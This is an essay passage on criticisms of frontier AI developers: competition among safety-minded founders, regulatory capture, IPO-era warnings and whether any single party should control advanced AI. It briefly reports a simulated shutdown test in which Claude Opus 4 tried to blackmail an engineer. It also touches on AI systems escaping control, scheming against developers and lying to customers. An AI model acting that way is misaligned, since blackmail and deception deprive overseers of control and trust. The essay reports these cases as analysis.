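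Ruthenis asked whether any laboratory had made a real sacrifice for safety in the previous four years, and could think of only one candidate, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic also delayed the release of the first Claude, but Amodei agreed to that before ChatGPT existed, when waiting a few months may have seemed a fairly small sacrifice. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named an older exception, saying that Demis Hassabis had turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google because Google promised an ethics board, though Google did not keep its promise.

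### How sincere concern becomes competition

Together, these criticisms describe how people who sincerely fear AI can come to compete for rank without any of them deciding to seek power for its own sake.

The founders believe they are unusually careful. That belief alone is harmless, because a careful person who thinks other developers are careful enough has no reason to compete with them. To have a reason to compete, the founders must also distrust their rivals, as Musk distrusted Hassabis and as Sutskever and Brockman came to distrust Musk. Once they hold both beliefs, they care who is ahead and see a rival's gain as a loss for everyone.

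Staying ahead takes chips, money, researchers and political support. Ordinary companies want these things too, but their owners can decide that the business is big enough. A founder who thinks the future depends on outpacing a reckless competitor can't stop seeking more of them until the competitor stops.

Then the company hires people who find this reasoning convincing, and those who stop believing it tend to leave. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 200 of them doubt its strategy. If 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave each year, and nobody is replaced, the doubters' share will fall from 20% to about 10% in three years, even if nobody changes their mind. Ben Thompson, a business analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic has "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". He contrasts it with OpenAI, which spent the years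 after ChatGPT divided over whether it was a research laboratory or a consumer company, and lost many of its people to Anthropic. Thompson regards Anthropic's unity as a commercial strength, but it also means that fewer employees are likely to object.

At the last step, the staff explain each compromise as a further act of responsibility. When Anthropic released its Fable model in June 2026, it said it would keep all customers' data for 30 days, even though it had promised some business customers that it would keep none of theirs. It said it needed the data to catch people trying to get around the model's safeguards. That is a plausible reason, but Thompson points out in Stratechery that usage data is also extremely valuable for improving models. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, but it kept access to it, which it could have given up by, for example, storing the data with a third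 party. Thompson thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety explanations, which is partly why they work so well.

By this stage the company's rank has become part of its safety plan, so it will defend its rank with the same conviction. This progression is not inevitable, because founders who could verify what their rivals were doing would have less reason to distrust them, and a company could deliberately keep staff who disagree with it.

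### Motivated reasoning

The last step depends on people's ability to persuade themselves, which psychologists have long studied as motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. Clever people can usually find one when the evidence is complicated.

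Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how taking a side can bias people's judgment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the documents from a real lawsuit over a road accident, with possible damages of up to $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When the students learned their roles before reading the documents, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle.

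The researchers assigned the roles at random, so earlier differences of opinion could not explain the gap between the two sides. Most of the bias seems to have arisen while the students were reading. People at a frontier developer are like the first group, because they already know which conclusion would suit their employer when they learn about each new danger.

Later work supports the finding. In *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (2020), David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger reported ten experiments, six of them preregistered, with 3,104 participants. Giving people a reason to argue for one side changed what they believed about a person's character and guilt. This happened even when they could earn money for being accurate, and even among professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it.

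### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something less good. If this effect is real, a company's record of safety work might make its next compromise easier.

In a well-known experiment, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin (2009) asked 46 students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then invited them to pledge up to $10 to charity. The students who had used flattering words pledged $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones. But Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate this work with larger groups, and in 2014 reported no licensing effect.

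In 2015 Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, the typical person who had just done something good would behave worse than about 62% of people who had not. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were less likely to publish studies that didn't find the effect. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to slightly below zero.

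A more recent analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, covering over 100 experiments, found an effect of roughly 0.6 when other people could see the good deed and only about 0.1 when they could not. If that holds up, licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience, and would be more relevant to a company that announces its safety commitments than to one that keeps them quietly.

### From individuals to companies

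None of these experiments took place at an AI company, and a company may not behave like an individual. However, the evidence on motivated reasoning carries over fairly well. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. The unions chose districts where teachers earned about $700 a year more than in the ones the boards chose, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed most. These were experienced people speaking for organisations, with real money at stake.

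Companies can make the bias worse, because colleagues have the same interest and, at a frontier developer, often own stock. Companies can also take steps against it that an individual can't, such as paying someone to argue the opposite case or giving the decision to people who won't profit from it.

The evidence for moral licensing is much weaker for companies. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) studied 49 large American firms and found that those with better records of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly, especially when the chief executive cared about appearing moral. The sample is small, and firms with a lot to hide may have more reason to do good works, which could also explain the result. In a field experiment with more than 3,000 temporary online workers, John List and Fatemeh Momeni found that about a fifth more of them shirked when their employer gave to charity,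 but this may not apply to executives deciding whether to release a model.

The critics' claim that sincere people will find good reasons for profitable decisions therefore has reasonable support. Their argument doesn't need the idea that safety work gives a company moral permission to be reckless, and shouldn't rely on it.

### Can anything count against this model?

An argument can't be tested if it fits both good and bad behaviour. A critic can dismiss a company's precaution as easy or good for its image, and if the precaution required a large sacrifice, the critic can say the company was trying to gain influence.

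A restriction in Anthropic's Fable model shows how difficult it can be to tell from a decision alone whether the motive was safety or business. Anthropic at first planned to secretly make the model less useful to anyone developing a frontier language model, saying it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. After criticism, it switched to openly handing requests for help with such work to an older model. Thompson, quoted in Reece (2026), said he saw a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision" where Anthropic's supporters saw a "regrettable but understandable safety decision".

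But the safety and business explanations predict different behaviour towards careful rivals. If Anthropic's concern is poor safeguards, it should be willing to help a rival whose safeguards are as good as its own, whereas a concern about competition would lead it to refuse every rival. By Anthropic's own account, its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that account mentions no exception for careful competitors. This favours the business explanation, though Anthropic could reply that it cannot reliably tell which competitors are careful.

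Ruthenis deserves credit for saying in advance what would change his mind. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. While the dispute was unresolved, he put most of his probability on four outcomes: Anthropic would give in, the government would force it to comply, it would appear to win and then yield gradually, or it would refuse and the government would destroy it. He said he would think significantly better of the company if it lost the partnership at great cost but survived as a frontier laboratory.

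So far, events have come closest to the outcome he did not expect. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed it to stop contractors from using the company's products, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation two to one, and Anthropic has challenged that decision. The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Fable, which Thompson thought made rival models feel small.

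It is less clear that the dispute did Anthropic much harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's first announcement might have ruined the company if the government had carried it out in full, but Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the formal notice was narrow and "won't be too disruptive". One of Ruthenis's readers went further and said that Anthropic was asserting its own power over the government. Thompson also takes the dispute as evidence that Anthropic wants the final say over AI.

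That reading may be correct about Anthropic's motives, but it abandons the prediction that made Ruthenis's model worth testing, which was that responsible behaviour would give way whenever it required a serious sacrifice. Anthropic lost a major customer and risked losing much more, and it did not give way. This counts against his claim that such commitments fail every time. But one case cannot show that Anthropic would also hold firm if it had to give up a lead over OpenAI, which Ruthenis predicts no frontier laboratory will do.

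## The case that safety warnings protect market position

Ngo, Habryka and Ruthenis fear advanced AI themselves. Other critics mostly doubt the danger or think the companies are warning about the wrong one, and they ask what a developer gains from its warnings. David Sacks and the French AI researcher Yann LeCun say the warnings help developers win rules that burden smaller rivals. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial research firm PitchBook, say the warnings reassure investors before a share listing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, say the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing.

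One of these charges could be true of a company without the others being true. The company would also support different rules depending on which charge was true, and outsiders can check which rules it supports more easily than they can check its motives.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. A rule can do this even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $10 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The law would cost Anthropic about 0.06% of that, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose half of it.

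In 1983 another American economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules often have sincere supporters too. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists backed them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The two groups didn't need to conspire, since the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

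In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" story to AI. In that story, sincere reformers and people who stand to profit support the same restrictions, and Andreessen cast chief executives as the bootleggers. The two groups are harder to separate at frontier developers, where the same person can fear a catastrophe and own shares that a strict law would make more valuable.

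When both groups want a law, its details can show whose interests it serves. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States supported the same rules. The rules in effect made new power stations fit scrubbers to remove sulphur from their smoke, whereas a simple limit on emissions would have let some stations burn cleaner western coal instead. The scrubber requirement protected eastern producers from western competition, at great expense and with little extra benefit to the air. If safety is mainly an excuse, an AI developer would be expected to support restrictions that hurt its competitors even when those restrictions do little to reduce the danger.

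### Does Anthropic want to regulate its rivals away?

Sacks says that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). He compares these rules to the DMV, the office where Americans wait for driving licences, and expects AI models to face similar delays while China moves ahead. LeCun has made similar arguments about sidelining competitors, according to Daily Sabah.

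Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or cover only the most advanced models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork, but it is weaker for a cheap rival whose model gets close to the frontier. That rival may lose its exemption just as it starts to take Anthropic's customers.

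*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei supports a regulator like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and funds itself by charging them fees. An industry that funds its own regulator has an obvious way to influence it. Amodei says the right rules would also restrain the power of frontier companies, and that AI concentrates power mainly because the best models need so much computing power.

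Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the harm to competition. A regulation can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. Restaurant chains, for example, probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and their customers are better off with the rules.

The charge of regulatory capture fits OpenAI less well. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company hoping to burden small rivals with compliance costs should have welcomed audits, unless the proposals spared those rivals. Bores's complaint that technology companies call for caution in public and pay lobbyists to prevent it is almost the opposite of Sacks's.

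Anthropic's warnings may also have led to restrictions on its own products. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to disable both temporarily. Critics said it had helped bring about the ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) relayed a Financial Times analysis of the words in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements that year. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI. The ban fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that protect it, although such a strategy can misfire.

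### The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Critics could use open-weight models to test the capture accusation. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't charge for each use. That makes these models a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, which sells access to closed ones. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there.

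In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. A White House official said Moonshot had built it by improperly distilling American models, which means training it on their outputs. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, and some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models.

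State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* reported that 25 companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) put the number of signatories at 77. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and Sacks and others said it was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors that threatened its business.

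If these critics were right, Anthropic should have wanted the ban. Three days later Amodei rejected it in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that one would do nothing about his main fears. An authoritarian government could still build a powerful model in secret, and terrorists could still download one, because the ban would restrict legitimate American businesses rather than them. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. The ban was the equivalent of the scrubber rule, and he opposed it for the right reason. His denial can't rule out private lobbying, but a company that wanted a ban would have been unwise to publish the best argument against it.

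The measures Amodei did support are harder to interpret. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The first two would slow Moonshot, which would help Anthropic commercially as well as serve the national security purpose he gave. The testing rule would apply to Anthropic too, and he said it should spare less capable models from start-ups and universities. But it could favour closed developers. If testers find that a model helps people make biological weapons, a closed developer can block those requests and monitor its users, whereas an open-weight developer cannot control the model once people download it.

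That difference might justify stricter treatment of open models, and Amodei gave it as his reason for disagreeing with part of the letter. The signatories argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei replied that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. He wanted testing to decide the question.

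OpenAI's signature also weakens the purely commercial explanation, because OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models and Moonshot threatens it in much the same way. OpenAI may have signed because a letter required little of it, or the two companies may really disagree about the risk. The other signatories weren't neutral either. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang led the campaign, sells the chips needed to run open models.

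The dispute therefore counts against the strongest version of the charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic will support any rule that hurts its rivals. It doesn't rule out a milder version, because everything Amodei proposed was also compatible with Anthropic's commercial interests.

### Reassuring investors

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a preliminary application for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Both were also discussing how the industry might slow down. Marcus said this talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address public hostility to AI. That September, Rolfes argued in an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, that the leading companies were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and for suppliers of chips and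 computing power, and so creating "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors.

A company that warns mainly to impress investors can be expected to favour promises that attract attention but require little of it. Anthropic's June proposal for a temporary global halt to frontier development looks like one, because it would apply only if no competitor used the halt to get ahead. Daily Sabah reported that this condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. But a sincere company facing the collective action problem that Clark describes might attach the same condition.

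Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is more revealing because the company wrote it for investors. In it, Anthropic presents safety as an asset that also carries risks. The company said that it took a "different approach from that of a typical company" and suggested that it was best placed to deal with the dangers of AI. But it admitted that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), it added that the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation and put customers off, however the court cases ended.

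Rolfes's firm, PitchBook, was also unsure that Anthropic's mission would appeal to shareholders. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0, partly because the company has a legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns. It expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, so the score could fall by as much as 2.5 points but rise by no more than 0.5.

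Anthropic's IPO prospectus attracted attention for its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone proves little, since the risk section of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to disclose every risk, including existential ones.

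In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing and tried to sound like a normal company. He thought it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic talked about catastrophe mainly to excite investors, it should have done so most forcefully in this filing. Its restraint suggests that its public warnings are mainly for other people, such as lawmakers, recruits or the general public. Critics also have a different reason for suspicion, because the company seems to have softened its message for the people whose money it wanted.

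The listing cannot explain where the warnings came from, because OpenAI's founders were already sharing their fears in 2015 and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In response to the charge, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that company's recent pause in training. The prospect of a listing could still have affected how often and how prominently the companies warned.

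Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Talk of extinction did not scare investors away, but the sale doesn't show that it attracted them. OpenAI may list in 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If its warnings grow stronger before the sale and fade soon afterwards, Marcus's explanation will look more plausible.

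### Drawing attention from present harms

Whittaker argues that "the real danger is not in the future" but already here, in job losses, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Shoker says that talk of existential risk has again drawn attention away from present dangers, and points out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy has focused on future catastrophes from the start and neglected ordinary failures, such as chatbot errors. People have also used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data.

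If warnings serve as a distraction, we would expect a developer to support rules about rare disasters but not rules about everyday harm. The damage thresholds in Anthropic's leaked draft bill fit this pattern. The company knows about the everyday harm, because it told investors that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", and that the risks to children may be especially acute (*Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, The New Republic, 2026). Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

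The Pentagon dispute does not fit this argument, because it was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are close to the subjects that Whittaker and Shoker say the companies avoid. A company trying to steer attention towards distant dangers would have had strong reason to give way quietly.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about future AI risks make people care less about present ones. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have time to pass only a few AI laws and might spend it on the wrong ones.

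Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears an AI catastrophe, thinks the companies' warnings distract people from that danger. He told the Associated Press that their talk tends to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address it. If he is right, a company can weaken demand for strong rules by loudly agreeing that the danger is real and then offering its own plan, including auditors it has chosen.

### Why a profitable warning can still be true

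Judging a claim by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. For example, a company that sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger.

Self-interest makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a company then warns about it. If the company would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener should stay at 10%. If it would have warned 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the listener should move up to about 14%. The warning could justify a figure below 10% only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was. Showing that Anthropic profits from its warnings is therefore a reason to give its word less weight and look for other evidence, but not a reason to conclude that AI is safe.

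The argument from profit would also discredit people who play down the risk, such as Huang. He has said that alarm about AI is excessive, and his company makes more money if customers keep buying chips. If profiting from a claim made it false, Anthropic's warnings and Huang's reassurance would both be false, which is impossible.

In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a November 2026 opinion article for the conservative outlet The Blaze, Charles Wilcox argued that Anthropic's record left it with "no business lecturing America" about responsible AI. One of his examples was an extreme simulated shutdown test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. The result may embarrass Anthropic, but it supports the company's claim that AI systems can behave dangerously.

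A company's profit motive matters more when it proposes a rule than when it describes a danger. Even if Amodei is right that a powerful open-weight model might help someone make a biological weapon, he could still favour a testing regime that suits Anthropic. Lawmakers can accept his warning but write the rule themselves.

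## The case that no single developer should be trusted with control

A developer can be careful, sincere and right about the dangers of AI and still have no good claim to control it. Some people therefore think that nobody should hold the position the companies are competing for, and that it is a mistake to ask which company or founder deserves trust. Sutskever and Brockman came close to this view in 2017, when they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

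People who take this view disagree about what to do instead. Some would spread the technology as widely as possible, some would put it under public authority, and others would ban its most powerful forms.

### Spreading the technology widely

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Altman responded with a blog post that tried to explain why AI companies fight so bitterly. He compared their struggle to the one over the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its wearer power over others and corrupts most people who touch it. The ring in his comparison was the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself (quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*).

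Altman's remedy was "for no one to have the ring". According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he thought the two obvious ways to do this were to give individuals more power through AI and to keep the democratic system in control. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder", but "not to have all the power".

Later that month he published a fuller statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or power would be spread among people. OpenAI wanted the second outcome, so it would give as many people as possible access to general AI. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and argued that concentrated power makes societies fragile.

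Giving everyone access to a capable AI could help small companies compete with large ones and let citizens check what officials tell them, but it wouldn't give them control over the AI. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will do, what it costs and when to withdraw it. A billion people could have accounts without gaining a say in those decisions. Open-weight models spread control much further, but OpenAI's business depends mainly on closed ones.

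heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out that OpenAI is itself one of the industry's most powerful companies, and that its stand against concentrated power could be a reaction to political pressure. Altman defends the company's enormous purchases of computing power as a way to make AI cheap for everyone. They may do that, but they also make OpenAI one of the few companies that could ever hold the ring.

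### Misuse by many hands

The hardest objection to spreading the technology is that some people would use it to kill. If 500 million people had an AI that could guide them through making a dangerous virus, and only one in ten million wanted to make one, that would still be 50 people. The world would then have to worry most about the intentions of the worst users, rather than those of a single organisation in control.

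Altman accepts that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. He wants society to build resilience by preparing defences, such as medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and by using AI to repair software before criminals can attack it. He and Pachocki compare this to the seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests that made cars safer. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because seatbelts became standard decades after cars did, and a reckless driver can't cause as much harm as a pandemic. Resilience would also come too late if Amodei is right that an attacker could turn a virus into a weapon long before a defence was ready.

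Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which presumably means restricting what people can do with its models. Restricting a dangerous model may be sensible, but if OpenAI makes that decision alone, it will be choosing who may use the most powerful AI. To avoid holding that power alone, it would need democratic control, the other half of Altman's remedy.

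### OpenAI and Anthropic on democratic control

Altman wrote in his April post that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* compared this with OpenAI's lobbying. The company had opposed SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor vetoed. During the debate over SB 53, California's later transparency law, it sent a sheriff to serve a subpoena at a non-profit advocate's home, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was influencing such groups. It had also lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and it backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally.

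OpenAI's efforts in California, Illinois and Europe all pushed towards weaker outside control of OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's wish for key decisions about AI to be "made via democratic processes". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, conceded that lobbying is to some extent part of the democratic process. A company can also oppose a bill because it is bad. In June Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. No such organisation exists, so supporting one demands much less of OpenAI than accepting a state law would.

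Critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block unsafe models after independent testing. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the think tank LawAI, thought the essay very good but said that the company had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what Amodei proposed. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

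### Why legitimacy matters

The case for public authority would hold even if every AI company behaved well. If a project became powerful enough to take over the world, everyone else would live by its permission, and so would not be free even if it treated them kindly. Companies normally gain influence by persuading people or selling them things, which is legitimate because people can refuse. But nobody could refuse a project that had a decisive strategic advantage.

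Such power might also change the people who held it. Most of us behave decently partly because we depend on others who can object, leave or compete with us. Someone with overwhelming power no longer depends on them, and an organisation about to gain such power will attract people who want it for themselves. The founders' good character today is therefore limited evidence of how the organisation would behave later.

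A government has a better claim than a company to control advanced AI, because citizens can authorise it and vote it out. A coalition of governments might have a better claim still. But if AI advances quickly, officials may make the decisive choices before most citizens know there is anything to decide. A public project that citizens had not really agreed to would share much of the illegitimacy of a private one.

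### One Western project or several

In the most ambitious form of public authority, the United States and its allies would combine their frontier AI work in a single project, and only that project would train the most advanced models. Setting strict rules for several competing companies would be much less centralised.

The best argument for a single project is that it would take fewer risks. Each additional developer adds another chance that someone builds an AI that escapes human control, and developers who fear losing to one another have reason to rush. A single project could stop when it found a problem, without worrying that an American rival would carry on.

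A single project's model might also be harder to steal. Suppose spies had a 30% chance of stealing the model from each of three companies. If the attempts were independent, they would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. With only one project to target, they might concentrate their efforts and raise their chance to 50%, which is still lower. These figures are invented, and stealing from a single project that was far ahead might do more damage than stealing from one of three similar companies.

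The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate enormous power. With several projects, each can expose the others' mistakes, and customers or staff can leave one for another. If one project's AI turned out to be dangerous, the others might have safe systems that could help contain it.

Several projects also mean several attempts to solve the safety problem. One careful company could discover a reliable way to make AI do what people intend and share it with the rest. It could also produce such clear evidence of AI systems scheming against their developers that every company and government had to respond. If governments had picked one of today's leading developers at random and closed the others, they might have closed the one that would have made the discovery. But companies don't readily share valuable secrets with competitors, and customers may buy a capable model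 even if it sometimes lies to them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Suppose a careful project builds a safe AI three months before a careless one builds a dangerous AI. If the safe AI can protect people, having several projects is useful because one project's success can make up for another's failure. If destruction is much easier than protection, the three-month lead may help little, and only fewer attempts would make people much safer. People can also reasonably take a middle position and prefer two projects to either one or six.

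### Abuse by governments

A government could abuse advanced AI more thoroughly than a company could, because it also has an army, a police force and prisons. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and informers, and some of these people refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their consent. This is the strongest objection to public control, and it applies to democracies too, since an elected leader could use such a system to avoid losing elections.

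Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance shows how hard it can be to choose between trusting a developer and trusting the government. Someone who wants democratic control of AI could see the company as defying the public's representatives or as protecting the public from them.

A regulator that can block a dangerous model but can't use it has less power to abuse than a government that owns one. Amodei's proposal would only let the government block models, whereas a single national project would also let it use them. Officials could still abuse the power to block models by punishing a company they disliked.

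### Forbidding superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in force. Casar said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

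A ban on superintelligence that worked would reduce the danger. It would also leave companies no reason to compete over which of them deserved to build it.

Supporters of a ban think that slowing down would leave the danger in place. Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the accelerator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators can't safely approve models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Under such a system, companies might continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

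The most serious problem with a ban is enforcement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would lose a great deal of business under a pause, but the problem he describes is real. An American law would not stop a foreign company such as Moonshot, and if foreign models overtook American ones, Congress would face pressure to repeal the law.

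A treaty could deal with this if governments could check on one another. Training a frontier model still requires very large data centres, which are hard to hide, so inspection is at least possible. Inspection would become harder as developers learned to get the same results with less computing power. The inspectors would also need authority over every large data centre in the world, which would make whoever directed them very powerful.

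Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning. AI already surpasses people at some intellectual tasks and fails at others, so a court would need a test for superintelligence, and developers would have an incentive to stop just short of meeting it. The measurement problem that Westover and Sheffield raise against case-by-case approval therefore also applies to banning a particular level of capability. A pause would be easier to define because it could cover every training run above a fixed size.

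An imperfect ban could still be worthwhile if it delayed most developers by several years. It would be much less attractive if only developers who ignored the law kept working.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Saying that nobody should control AGI can itself be a way to compete for trust. People are often more willing to give power to someone who doesn't seem to want it, and it is easy to say that you don't want it.

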